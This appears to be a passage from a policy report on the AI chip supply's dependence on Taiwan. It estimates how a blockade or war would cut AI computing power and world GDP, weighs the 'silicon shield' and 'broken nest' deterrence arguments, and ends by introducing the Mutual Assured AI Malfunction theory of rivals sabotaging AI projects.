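Four months of deliveries is also an assumption. Epoch AI assumes that a processor takes about three months to go from sale to use. At the end of 2025, it estimated that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold and 16 million were in operation. (One H100-equivalent is the rated computing power of an Nvidia H100, a processor that began shipping in 2022.) The working stock would therefore keep growing for about three months even if no chips left Taiwan after the first day. If aircraft kept flying during a blockade, Taiwan's plants might also ship chips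 for the eight weeks or so before their electricity failed, extending deliveries to about five months.

| Deliveries continue for | After one year, if the stock would have tripled | After one year, at 2.6 times a year | After two years, at 2.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 44% | 49% | 19% |
| 4 months | 48% | 53% | 20% |
| 5 months | 53% | 57% | 22% |

An extra month or two of deliveries matters much less than a second year without them. The last column is based on growth otherwise continuing at the same rate, which is far from certain.

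The loss looks larger when measured by the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips, and newer processors have improved more in these than in raw arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in the same year. At that rate, if deliveries continued for only four months, capacity after a year would be 36% of what was expected.

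### Supply from elsewhere, and chips that fail

In the table, we assume that nobody outside Taiwan makes AI processors. The largest exception we can quantify is Huawei, whose main manufacturer is SMIC in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. If the world's stock of 20 million grows to 2.6 times its size during the year, it will gain about 32 million, so Huawei's share of the new supply is a little under 3%. Including that supply would raise the result from 53% to 54%.

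If Taiwan's output were lost, TSMC's Arizona plant would help less than its own output suggests. The chips on the first Nvidia wafer made there still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, as Jacobs points out in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*. Until new packaging plants open elsewhere, Nvidia's Arizona wafers can't become AI processors without Taiwan.

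General figures for chip capacity understate the risk to AI. Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic capacity at 62%, using data for 2024. If the remaining 38% meant that 38% of new AI processors kept arriving, the world would have 71% of its expected computing power after a year, compared with 54% if none arrived. But much of the capacity outside Taiwan belongs to Intel and Samsung, and neither could quickly start making processors that Nvidia designed for TSMC's processes.

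Chips also fail, and a cutoff would prevent owners from replacing them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind many of these estimates, does not subtract retired processors. It notes that chips generally last several years and that most of the stock is less than two years old. If a tenth of all processors failed each year, whether or not there was a crisis, the 53% would fall only to about 51%. Failures would matter much more in a cutoff lasting several years.

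Some AI companies could escape much of the shortage by taking computing power from other users. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. A year after deliveries stopped, a company that had doubled its share of the world's stock would have about as much computing power as if deliveries had continued and its share had stayed the same. Chipmakers did something similar in 2026 when they outbid other users for helium. Outbidding others for processors would be harder, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own about 71% of the world's AI computing power and need much of it themselves.

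### Would American or Chinese AI lose more?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that an invasion of Taiwan would hurt Western AI more than Chinese AI. They expect a country's power to depend increasingly on how many AI chips it has, and they want the United States to make its own. Their claim about an invasion is plausible because Nvidia depends on TSMC for nearly all its AI processors, while Huawei can get chips from SMIC.

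Without Taiwan's output, the United States would lose almost all of its new AI processors, and China would lose a smaller share. In December 2025 TrendForce forecast that Chinese suppliers would win about half of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. If that forecast is right, China would lose roughly half of its new processors.

But the United States would start far ahead. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share of the computing power delivered since 2022 at about 10%, including chips made in China. If the world had 52 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, the United States would have about 37 million and China about 5 million. If Taiwan's output then stopped and Huawei kept producing 880,000 H100-equivalents a year, the American lead would narrow from about seven to one to about six to one in twelve months.

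China would catch up only if the cutoff lasted for years and Huawei grew quickly. If Huawei doubled its output every year and the United States received no new processors, China would catch up in the fifth year. It would happen sooner because many of the American processors would be worn out or obsolete by then, but new plants outside Taiwan would delay it.

Huawei would also struggle to grow that fast, because it has depended on foreign parts, including chips from Taiwan. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside a processor) from TSMC, in violation of export controls. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its remaining foreign parts in 2026. About a third of the 1.5 million processors it is likely to make that year would use stockpiled or smuggled HBM from abroad. With only Chinese HBM, its output could stay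 at about 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

These figures are estimates, but the gap is too wide for ordinary errors to change the conclusion. Even at the top of Epoch AI's range, Huawei's output in 2026 is 6% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated 4%, even assuming that Huawei would make two million chips. Both comparisons use rated performance, which probably makes Huawei look stronger than it is because its software is less mature.

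China would also have less access to foreign computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Epoch AI explains that this estimate excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, which American rules generally allow. In a war, the United States would very probably stop the rentals, and smugglers would have few new chips to sell.

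Hendrycks and colleagues are therefore probably right that a cutoff would slow the growth of American AI computing more than China's. China would still not pull ahead for several years, and a blockade lasting a few months would barely change the balance between the two countries.

### Estimates of the economic cost

AI processors are only a small part of what the world would lose. Phones, cars and factory machines all need chips, and a war would also disrupt shipping and trade. Estimates of the total differ widely:

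| Estimate | Event | Loss in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group, 2022 | Blockade | More than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk |
| Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), 2022 | Loss of Taiwan's chips | 11% of US output |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | War | About $10 trillion |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | Blockade | 5.3% of world GDP (about $5.9 trillion); US 3.2%, China 8.9% |
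| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | War between the US and China | 9.6% of world GDP ($10.6 trillion); US 6.6%, China 11% |

Rhodium Group, an American research firm, warns that all such estimates are rough, partly because companies keep important data on the chip supply chain private. Its $2 trillion estimate is the narrowest in the table. It leaves out sanctions and any military response, and most of it, as much as $1.6 trillion, is revenue that companies would lose without Taiwanese chips. Lost revenue can exceed the resulting loss of GDP. For example, when a phone maker that imports some of its parts loses a $1,000 sale, its country's GDP falls by less than $1,000.

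The SIA's 11% is the hardest to assess because, according to Jacobs, the study is classified, so outsiders can't check its method. The figure is more than three times Bloomberg Economics' estimate of the American loss in a blockade, and well above its estimate for a war. The SIA represents American chip companies, which were seeking government subsidies for new fabs in 2022 and had an interest in a high figure. The estimate may still be right, but that interest is a reason to give it less weight than a study with a published method.

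Bloomberg Economics adds up losses from a chip shortage, lost trade and a fall in financial markets. In a blockade, it assumes that makers of advanced electronics such as smartphones cut output by 60%, and that makers of cars and other goods with older chips cut theirs by 30%. It then uses data on what industries buy from each other to estimate the effect on their suppliers, such as metal producers that sell to carmakers. For trade, it assumes that the United States and China impose 50% tariffs on each other's goods in the blockade. In the war, it assumes that they stop trading altogether and that military action closes or slows ports across East Asia.

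The newer study uses trade data for 2022 instead of 2018, but its figure for a war is almost the same as the one in Bloomberg Economics' 2024 report. The Public's undated article *A potential war by China over Taiwan would cost the EU* gives the firm's estimate as a fall of more than 8% in world GDP, which may come from another version of the model.

### How much of the loss is due to chips?

Bloomberg Economics attributes most of the loss in a blockade to chips, but doesn't give a share. Industries that use chips as inputs produce 5.3% of the world's value added, or almost $6 trillion a year. (The estimated loss from a blockade is also 5.3% of world GDP, by coincidence.) If these industries' output fell by 30 to 60%, we estimate that the direct loss would be about $1.8 trillion to $3.5 trillion, or 1.6 to 3.2% of world GDP. Tariffs, weaker markets and losses at the industries' suppliers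 would make up the rest of the loss from a blockade.

Rhodium's $2 trillion estimate falls within this range for direct losses, so the two firms may disagree less about the immediate damage from a blockade than their totals suggest. Much of the difference probably comes from the knock-on effects that Bloomberg Economics adds.

Chips probably account for a smaller share of the loss in a war. Production outside China would fall by 75% in advanced electronics and 65% in the other industries that use chips. In China, which would keep its own older chips at home, the drop would be 30%. The direct loss from the chip shortage could therefore be at most about 4% of world GDP, out of a total of 9.6%. A more exact split isn't possible because the model counts only the larger effect when an industry suffers from both a chip shortage and lost trade.

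The estimated loss depends most on how well manufacturers could adapt. Bloomberg Economics assumes that a factory with 30% fewer chips makes 30% fewer goods, because a car can't be finished if even one cheap chip is missing. In practice, companies could reduce the loss by using the chips they had for their most valuable products, redesigning other products or drawing on stocks. But if a shortage of a few irreplaceable Taiwanese chips halted every industry that uses chips, the loss in a war would exceed 15% of world GDP.

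According to ITIF (2025), a technology think tank in Washington, a US International Trade Commission working paper estimates that a major disruption in Taiwan would raise the price of logic chips in the United States by 59%. Many buyers could pay that, since a chip is often a small part of a product's cost. But higher prices would ration the available chips without ending the shortage, so companies that could not pay would still have to cut production.

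Some industries could adapt much better than others. In the war scenario, Apple could lose more than 90% of its iPhone sales, because only Taiwan makes iPhone processors. PC sales would fall by 30 to 40%. Intel supplies more than 70% of PC processors, so it could fill part of the gap. Carmakers get about 18% of their chips from Taiwan, and other countries can replace most of the older types more easily.

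### AI and the stock market

A fall in AI shares could make the American loss worse than these models predict. The largest technology companies make up more than 30% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and TSMC's ten biggest customers have a combined market value of $14 trillion. Bloomberg Economics assumes that a war would raise market volatility about as much as Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine did. It accepts that this may be too mild, because share prices and investment in the United States now depend heavily on optimism about AI.

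*The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*, a Financial Times opinion article carried by The Straits Times, predicts that a serious disruption would suddenly stop AI investment. Spending on new data centres would fall if there were no processors to put in them. But companies that already owned processors might be able to charge customers much more to use them, which would limit the harm to Amazon and Microsoft. Nvidia would suffer more because it would have little left to sell.

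### Which economy would lose more?

Bloomberg Economics expects China to lose 2.8 times as large a share of its GDP as the United States in a blockade, and 1.7 times as large a share in a war. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply. The two estimates are only partly independent, since both trace chips through the same kind of data on trade between industries. China is more exposed because it assembles a large share of the world's electronics, so more of its factories would stand idle for lack of chips.

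Countries near the fighting would do worse than either. Bloomberg Economics expects a war to cut GDP by 23% in South Korea and 14.7% in Japan, partly because it would affect their ports. For Taiwan, Bloomberg assumes a 40% fall in a war, based on other modern wars, and estimates a 12.5% fall in a blockade. It expects a war to cut the European Union's GDP by 10.9%, a larger fall than in the United States.

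Bloomberg Economics made both scenarios last a full year so that they would be easy to compare. It thinks a war might last only a few months and a blockade would end much sooner than a year. A shorter crisis would cost less, but not proportionally less, because the fabs could take months to recover.

### RAND's exercise

Economic models leave out how governments would respond. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in which the research institute RAND put this question to people from the US executive branch, Congress and several industries that depend on chips. Participants considered one scenario in which China took over Taiwan peacefully and another in which Taiwan resisted.

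The United States came out badly in both and never gained an advantage. There were generally no good short-term options, because nobody had built enough fabs elsewhere beforehand. Helping Taiwan resist could cause economic turmoil so long and severe that American politicians could not sustain the policy. Trying to replace the lost chips would probably reduce American and allied output in the long term. Most players had not known how long new fabs would take to build or how much they would cost.

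A single exercise is weak evidence of what would happen, since other players might have chosen differently. RAND's full report also uses the outdated 92% figure for advanced logic. But a more accurate figure would hardly have helped the players, because no other country could have replaced the lost capacity within months.

The economic estimates above mostly leave out a peaceful takeover by China. The fabs could keep running after one, so the world might not lose any chips at first. The problem for the United States would be China's control of the fabs. Bloomberg Economics suggests that Washington might then extend its export controls to Taiwan, which could cause the shortage that the peaceful takeover had avoided.

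Martin and colleagues argue that the side better able to withstand the loss of Taiwan's chips will have the advantage. The later GDP estimates suggest this would be the United States. Martin and colleagues' exercise suggests the opposite because it also covered how much hardship American voters would accept, which none of the economic models measures.

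## Does the concentration of fabs in Taiwan deter an attack?

Taiwan's chip industry probably makes an invasion somewhat less attractive to China, but no public evidence shows that chips have ever changed a decision in Beijing. The "silicon shield" is the claim that the industry protects the island, either because China needs the chips or because the United States needs them and would fight to protect them. Neither reason would do much to deter a quarantine, and new fabs in Arizona reduce America's need for Taiwan's chips much more than they reduce China's.

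### Addison's original argument

The idea goes back to Craig Addison, a Hong Kong journalist who covered the electronics industry. Addison (2000) argued in *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* that a Chinese attack would cut off much of the world's supply of computer hardware and wipe trillions of dollars off the value of technology companies in the United States, Japan and Europe. He thought the United States would therefore very likely defend the island. His model was the Gulf War of 1991, in which he believed an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait mainly to protect the supply of oil.

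Addison's claims grew stronger over time. In 2000 he wrote that the shield gave Taiwan "some protection". Shortly before his book on the subject came out, Addison (2001) called Taiwan's technology role "an effective means of defense". In a 2022 article for SemiWiki, he wrote that Taiwan made 90% of the world's information technology products when the book was published. That can't be right, because his 2000 article ranks Taiwan third in hardware, behind the United States and Japan.

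His reasoning also changed. Addison says that the book relied on American self-interest, while his 2009 documentary argued that China would hold back to avoid harming itself. By then Taiwanese companies had moved much of their laptop and phone production to the mainland, so a war would have hurt Chinese factories too. Chih-Yuan Lu, a chip executive he interviewed, saw a danger in the industry's value. He compared it to a piece of jade that attracts robbers to an owner who can't defend himself.

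### Does China hold back because it needs the chips?

The argument that the concentration of fabs in Taiwan deters an attack has three premises: China depends on chips from Taiwan, an attack would cut them off, and China's leaders would rather give up an attack than lose the chips.

There is good evidence that China depends on Taiwan's chips. Bloomberg Economics expects a year-long blockade to cost China 8.9% of its GDP, and attributes most of the worldwide loss to chips. In *Silicon Triangle*, the political scientists Kharis Templeman and Oriana Skylar Mastro report that more than 90% of the chips China uses are imports or the products of foreign companies. In early 2021 chips made up over half of Taiwan's exports to China, mostly for assembly into goods that China then sold abroad. An invasion would also very probably cut off the supply.

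There is much less evidence that losing Taiwan's chips would change China's decision on whether to attack. Cliff (2022), in *Broken Nest*, a US Army War College podcast, argues that unification would bring Beijing almost no material gain, since people and goods already moved freely across the strait. Its value is mainly symbolic, so outsiders can't work out how much loss China's leaders would accept for it. A war would also put at risk the more than $600 billion of goods that China sold each year to the United States and Japan alone. Leaders who had accepted that loss might well accept losing Taiwan's chips too.

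Cliff agrees with Eric Chan of the US Air Force that the damage from losing chips would be minor compared with the total cost of a war. They probably understate the damage, since by Bloomberg Economics' figures a chip shortage could directly cause up to about two-fifths of the world's economic loss in a war. But most of the loss would still come from other causes.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows that economic threats can fail to prevent a war. Patrick Mendis and Hon-Min Yau point out in *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* (The National Interest) that repeated threats of sanctions did not stop Vladimir Putin. He may have expected a quick victory or weak sanctions, however, so the case does not show that such threats always fail.

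### Would the United States fight for the chips?

The American version of the argument holds only if the United States depends on Taiwan's chips, fighting could preserve the supply, and China expects the United States to fight for this reason.

By share of TSMC's revenue, the US depends on the company more than China does. Templeman and Mastro report that 64% of TSMC's revenue in 2021 came from the US market and 10.3% from Chinese firms. But many of the chips sold to American companies go into products assembled in China, so revenue understates how much Chinese factories need TSMC's chips.

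Fighting probably could not preserve the chip supply in an invasion. Iraqi troops retreating from Kuwait set fire to more than 600 oil wells, and crews had put out the last fire by November 1991, but a destroyed fab would take three to five years to replace. Fighting is more likely to preserve the supply in a blockade, since American convoys could bring fuel to fabs that were short of electricity but still intact.

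Britain and France did not fight for the Confederacy in the American Civil War, although it had grown about three-quarters of the world's cotton and expected this to force them to intervene on its side. The wartime cotton shortage caused severe unemployment in the English county of Lancashire, but both countries turned to cotton from India and Egypt, according to an essay by Meng Kit Tang in Ketagalan Media (2026). Kuwait and the Confederacy differ from Taiwan in too many ways to be a good basis for a forecast.

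There is some evidence that Beijing takes American dependence on Taiwan's chips seriously. Templeman and Mastro cite Chinese writers who suggest that the need for chips may be a major reason for the United States to defend Taiwan. But Washington had other reasons long before it needed the chips. President Truman sent the US Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait in 1950, 37 years before TSMC was founded. President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups in 1996. Addison interpreted this as a warning not to disrupt Taiwan's exports, but gave no evidence that exports were the reason.

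Dependence could also make the United States less willing to fight, as RAND's exercise suggested. A president facing a severe chip shortage might prefer an early settlement, even on terms that favoured China.

### The broken nest proposal

In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) start from the view that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. If so, a threat to defeat the invasion would no longer deter it. They propose threatening instead to make victory too damaging to China to be worthwhile. The title comes from a Chinese proverb meaning that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest.

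McKinney and Harris propose that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invades. The United States and its allies would prepare to stop chip exports to China, and Taiwan would publicise plans to strike chip plants on the mainland. Taiwan would also plan for armed resistance after a conquest, and the United States might approve allies such as Japan building nuclear weapons. McKinney and Harris don't expect any of these punishments to be enough alone.

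In "Broken Nest: Deterring China from Invading Taiwan", Jared McKinney and Peter Harris argue that losing Taiwan's chips would halt China's high-tech industries during the war and damage its economy for years afterwards. That would threaten the Communist Party's development goals for 2035 and 2049, and its claim to rule, which depends partly on economic growth. They want to make Taiwan "unwantable".

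Much of this damage would occur without the threat, because an invasion would probably stop the fabs anyway. The main thing the threat adds is that China could not restart them later. We can put the choice in a simple formula:

net gain from attacking = chance of success × (value of Taiwan + value of working fabs) − cost of war − cost of lost chips

Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese leaders see an 80% chance of success. They value Taiwan at 100 points and working fabs at 10, and expect the war to cost 75 and the lost chips 15:

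0.8 × (100 + 10) − 75 − 15 = −2

If waiting is worth zero, China's leaders don't attack. If they are sure Taiwan would destroy the fabs, the value of attacking falls to −10, which widens the margin of safety. But if they value Taiwan at 150, attacking is worth 38 with working fabs and 30 without them, so they attack either way. The threat to destroy the fabs can change the decision only when the other costs and benefits nearly balance.

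McKinney and Harris also think that waiting is becoming more costly for Beijing as Taiwanese identity moves away from China. If leaders valued waiting at −5 instead of zero, they would choose an attack they valued at −2. The proposal therefore calls for Washington to reassure Beijing by stating clearly that it has no plans to support Taiwan's independence. Chan replies that this is already American policy, and that polls show most Taiwanese favour keeping the island's present status, according to Cliff.

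### What would make the threat credible?

Once an invasion had begun, Taiwan would have a strong reason not to carry out a threat to destroy its fabs. Doing so would wipe out the island's main industry and might do nothing to stop the troops. Beijing could foresee this and ignore the threat.

McKinney and Harris suggest a mechanism that would automatically destroy Taiwan's chip industry once an invasion was confirmed, so that nobody could back out. Taiwan's leaders would also commit themselves publicly, and allies would plan to evacuate and shelter its chip engineers. However, a false alarm could set off an automatic system and destroy the industry in peacetime. McKinney later wrote that the reported but unconfirmed remote shut-off of EUV machines would avoid accidental triggering, and that involving ASML and the Dutch government would make the threat more credible.

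The proposal's precedent is Sweden, which threatened to wreck its own iron mines if Germany invaded during the Second World War. This is weak support, because Sweden sold Germany iron ore for most of the war. Germany could get the ore without invading, so we can't tell how much the threat mattered.

The Taiwanese government has never adopted the proposal. McKinney notes that senior officials publicly condemned a supposed American plan to bomb TSMC. Unless Taiwan had a secret plan that Beijing knew about, those statements would have made the threat harder to believe.

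### Objections and McKinney's replies

McKinney answered the main criticisms in 2024:

| Objection | McKinney's reply |
|---|---|
| China wanted Taiwan long before it had a chip industry | China has not invaded in 75 years because the costs were too high, and chips are now one of those costs |
| Destroying the fabs would hurt Taiwan and the world economy | An invasion would already do enormous harm, and the threat works only if the loss is certain |
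| The threat makes Taiwanese people distrust Washington | Chinese propaganda left out that the plan applied only to an invasion and was never for the United States to act alone |
| Cutting off foreign support would be enough | Chinese engineers would probably get the fabs working in time, so an invader could still hope to gain |

Sacks thinks Beijing would want Taiwan just as much if it were a poor farming island. Mendis and Yau add that China used force in the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954–55 and 1958, before Taiwan had a chip industry. These points show that China doesn't want Taiwan mainly for its chips, but McKinney is right that chips could still affect whether and when it attacks. Sacks also makes the stronger claim that leaders who chose war would already have accepted the economic cost, so the decision would never be close enough for chips to matter, but nobody outside the Chinese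 leadership can check this.

McKinney's reply about economic damage is convincing for the first months of a war, when the fabs would probably stop anyway. It is less convincing if Taiwan survives, because fabs that had only lost power could restart within months, whereas destroyed ones would take years to replace. A mechanism that destroyed the fabs automatically would sacrifice the industry even if the invasion then failed. This objection matters more if Cliff is right that McKinney and Harris overestimate China's ability to conquer the island.

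The critics have a stronger case about trust in Washington than McKinney allows. Chinese state media began writing about an American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan" in February 2023, and China's foreign minister repeated the phrase in March. McKinney and Harris had proposed that Taiwan's leaders make the threat to destroy the fabs. But according to Sacks, Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, had compared destroying them to Britain's sinking of French warships in 1940. Britain did that without France's consent. The idea of an American attack on TSMC therefore had some basis, though Chinese propaganda exaggerated it.

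Whether a cutoff would be enough depends partly on how well captured fabs would work without foreign support, and for how long. Governments can reverse a cutoff but not destruction, so they could offer to restore supplies in exchange for China's withdrawal. But Beijing might also expect them to give in once chips became scarce. McKinney prefers destruction because it removes that hope. Mendis and Yau prefer a chip embargo because it would do less harm to Taiwan.

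McKinney himself says that threatening to deny China the fabs improves deterrence only "on the margin" and that the effect is hard to measure.

### Do export controls weaken deterrence?

McKinney argues that export controls reduce what China would lose in a war, because an invasion can't cut off chips that China no longer receives. If controls removed chips worth 5 of the 15 points in the example, China would lose only 10 points' worth of chips by going to war. The result would rise from −2 to 3, enough to make an attack worthwhile.

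Export controls could also make Taiwan's fabs more valuable to China. If China failed to replace the chips it could no longer buy, it might see seizing the fabs as the only way to catch up. In the example, increasing the fabs' value from 10 to 20 points would raise the result from 3 to 11. McKinney concludes that export controls make a threat to disable the fabs more necessary. In the example, that threat would bring the result back down to −5.

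These two effects depend on how well China's own chip industry does. If China can replace Taiwan's chips, it has less to lose from a war but also less reason to seize the fabs. If it can't, the fabs become more valuable to it, and the controls have already taken away part of what it would lose in a war. Failure is therefore more dangerous for Taiwan, provided Chinese leaders believe they could make captured fabs work.

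Some influential Chinese commentators have treated the fabs as a prize. McKinney cites the economist Chen Wenling, who called in June 2022 for China to seize TSMC to protect its industrial security, and a columnist who described Taiwan's chip industry as a possible "springboard" for the Chinese economy. McKinney accepts that two examples don't settle the matter. Templeman and Mastro doubt the prize would be worth much, partly because foreign customers might not trust a TSMC under Chinese control with their designs.

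So far, the controls have probably removed only a small part of what China would lose. They mainly cover the most advanced chips and the machines that make them, while most of the damage in Bloomberg Economics' blockade scenario comes through ordinary industries such as phones, cars and machinery.

Taiwan may tighten the controls further. In June 2026 Global Times' *DPP authorities’ judicial abuse to undermine cross-Straits AI industrial chains* covered reports that the government might criminalise unauthorised exports of AI chips to China. In November Xinhua's *Mainland slams Taiwan's DPP authorities for sacrificing island's interests to follow U.S* (2026) reported Beijing's response to a wider proposal. A spokeswoman said attempts to contain China's development would never halt its progress.

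Xinhua's article adds that China's computing power for AI grew 146% in the year to September. That is about 2.5-fold, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 2.6-fold for the world. If the Chinese figure is reliable, the controls have not left China far behind the world's rate of growth. But the figure doesn't show how many of the chips were Chinese, the number that matters for McKinney's argument.

### Why a quarantine is harder to deter

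In a quarantine, China could pressure Taiwan while letting through enough fuel and materials to keep the fabs running. Chinese factories would still get their chips, so China would avoid most of the loss that is supposed to deter it.

A quarantine that let chip exports through would also make American intervention harder to justify. A president would have little reason to fight for chips that American companies were still receiving, and a battle could stop that supply.

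McKinney and Harris's broken nest threat would not apply to a quarantine, because its trigger is a confirmed invasion. Taiwan could extend the threat to cover a quarantine, but Beijing would probably not believe that the island would destroy its main industry over delayed cargoes.

China might even gain some control over exports. Chips leave Taiwan by air, so coast guard ships could not stop them. But China could tell exporters to follow its customs rules and delay fuel shipments to Taiwan if they refused. If the exporters gave in, China could let some countries buy freely and make others wait. This would let China use the fabs for influence while Taiwanese engineers kept them running, which would be difficult after an invasion.

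The plan could go wrong if shipping companies stayed away altogether, because the fabs could then lose power within about two months. So chips might deter China from tightening a quarantine too far, even if they didn't deter it from starting one.

### Do fabs abroad weaken Taiwan's protection?

New fabs in Arizona would hardly change what China stands to lose. In a war, the US government would very probably stop them from selling to China, so they could not replace the chips China now gets from Taiwan.

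New fabs in the United States would have two opposing effects on deterrence. The country would have less need to fight for Taiwan's supply, but it could also keep fighting for longer because its economy would suffer less. The fabs would therefore weaken deterrence if Beijing mainly doubts that America has enough reason to fight, and strengthen it if Beijing mainly doubts that America could keep fighting.

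American officials want to reduce dependence on Taiwan's fabs quickly. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said that the world can't have all its chipmaking "80 miles from China", according to Evertiq's *Taiwan pushes back on US calls to relocate semiconductor capacity* (2026). He wants the United States to have 40% of leading-edge manufacturing before the administration leaves office. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told a Taipei trade show in September that "concentration without resilience is a vulnerability", according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s chip prowess is built on democracy and rule of law* (2026).

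Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said it would be "impossible" to move 40% of the island's capacity to the United States. She and Lutnick were partly talking about different things, because the United States could reach 40% of world output by building new fabs without Taiwan closing any. That target still looks out of reach. Varadarajan and colleagues forecast an American share of 28% in 2032 for processes below 10 nm, though they made the forecast in 2024, before TSMC announced most of its current plans.

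Taiwan's government accepts investment abroad but wants to keep the newest technology at home. It repeated that aim in July 2026, after TSMC added $100 billion to its American plans, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). The government also requires TSMC's foreign fabs to stay at least two generations behind its Taiwanese ones, according to MEXC's *Apa arti kesepakatan AS-Taiwan bagi 'perisai silikon' pulau tersebut*, a repost of a CNBC report. Large investments also need the government's approval. By early July it had approved $44 billion for TSMC's American subsidiary, about a sixth of the $265 billion the company now plans to spend.

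In February, the opposition Kuomintang planned a bill that would tighten limits on using advanced Taiwanese chip technology abroad by requiring parliament's approval. The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, replied that companies might then move their research abroad, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti. Moving research would hurt Taiwan's position more than building factories abroad, because the island's lead depends on developing each process there first.

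Beijing also objects to the move. In July a spokesman for its Taiwan Affairs Office called TSMC's American investment a "token of allegiance" from Taiwan's government to Washington, according to Global Times' *Taiwan island’s DPP authorities assists US in seizing the island’s competitive industries* (2026). On 2 December, after reports that TSMC might spend $22.6 billion on a plant in Texas, another spokesperson said that transferring advanced production was part of hollowing out Taiwan's chip industry, according to a state television report on ifeng.com.

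If Chinese leaders saw the industry as a serious obstacle to taking Taiwan, they might welcome its departure. Their criticism of that departure could mean that they hope to control the industry one day, or it could simply be an attempt to turn Taiwanese voters against their government and the United States. Public statements can't show which is true.

Lyle Goldstein, an American analyst who favours a more restrained foreign policy, has the opposite worry. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (2026), he argues that TSMC's investment could help draw the United States into a war by giving it a larger economic interest in protecting Taiwan. He thinks the investment may come to look like "a large bribe", and that guarding TSMC's fabs could never justify American intervention.

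Goldstein's worry is more plausible over the next few years than in the long term. The Arizona fabs still depend on Taiwan for research, experienced engineers and much of their packaging, so a war would damage a large American investment as well as the supply of chips. As the fabs became more self-sufficient, they would give the United States less reason to protect Taiwan.

Roger Liu, in *Beyond the Silicon Shield*, also writes that investment abroad may secure more American support, but that moving too much advanced production or research could reduce Taiwan's value to its partners. Tang recommends moving some production while keeping the newest processes in Taiwan, and asking allies for clear security commitments in return. Such commitments could outlast Taiwan's technical lead, though a future American government might not keep them.

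Taiwan's lead in chipmaking is unlikely to disappear soon. Sravan Kundojjala, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, expects the island's fabs to keep deterring an attack until the end of the decade, according to MEXC. TSMC makes 2 nm chips in Taiwan now and plans to make them in Arizona by 2030.

### What evidence could show that chips affected Beijing's decisions?

Most of the debate concerns what Chinese leaders think, but very little of the evidence comes from them. A Taipei Times review of the updated version of Addison's documentary, released in 2022, noted that it still offered no insight from Beijing.

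The absence of war is weak evidence that the fabs deter an attack. China has also had to consider the US military, the difficulty of landing troops on the island and the risk to its wider economy. It also did not invade in the three decades after the 1958 crisis, when the world hardly depended on Taiwan's chips.

A simple calculation shows how little peace can tell us. Suppose the chance of 25 years without an invasion is 95% if chips deter China and 85% if they don't. Someone who starts out thinking that the two possibilities are equally likely should then raise the probability that chips deter China only to:

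0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 53%

China's behaviour could provide better evidence. If its need for chips restrains it, military pressure on Taiwan should rise as that need falls. China held more large exercises around the island after the 2022 export controls, but its forces also grew stronger and Taiwan elected a president whom Beijing considers a separatist, which could also explain the increase. Large stocks of foreign chips would suggest that China's leaders were preparing to lose access to them in a war, but export controls also give China a reason to stockpile.

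Records of private discussions would be more useful. In the American record of a 1975 meeting, which McKinney and Harris quote, Mao Zedong told the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, that he would not want Taiwan back at that moment because it was full of "counter-revolutionaries". The reason he gave for waiting had nothing to do with trade or technology, though he may not have told Kissinger everything he thought. A similar record from recent years would still be strong evidence if it showed Chinese leaders delaying an attack because of chips, especially if they were talking among themselves.

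## Would rival AI powers be deterred from sabotaging chip plants, or tempted?

A country that gets its AI chips from the same fabs as its rival has good reason to leave those fabs alone. A country with its own supplier has less to lose, and might be tempted if it thought nobody could trace the sabotage. Sabotaging a fab would be a poor way to stop a rival at the last moment, because it would barely slow an AI project that already had its processors. There are almost no real cases to go on, and most of the debate concerns Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 theory that is mainly about data centres.

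### The MAIM argument

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Superintelligence is AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. If only one country had it, that country might invent weapons nobody could match, or find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. The rivals couldn't rely on a promise not to do these things, and they would also be in danger if the country lost control of its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to sabotage such a project before it is finished.

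Rivals would respond to a project that threatens to upset the balance of power, most clearly an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. They would start with hidden interference and could escalate to open attacks on data centres and power plants, or to a wider conflict. A government that expects rivals to stop its project before it succeeds gains little by racing, so it has a reason to slow down and accept inspections.

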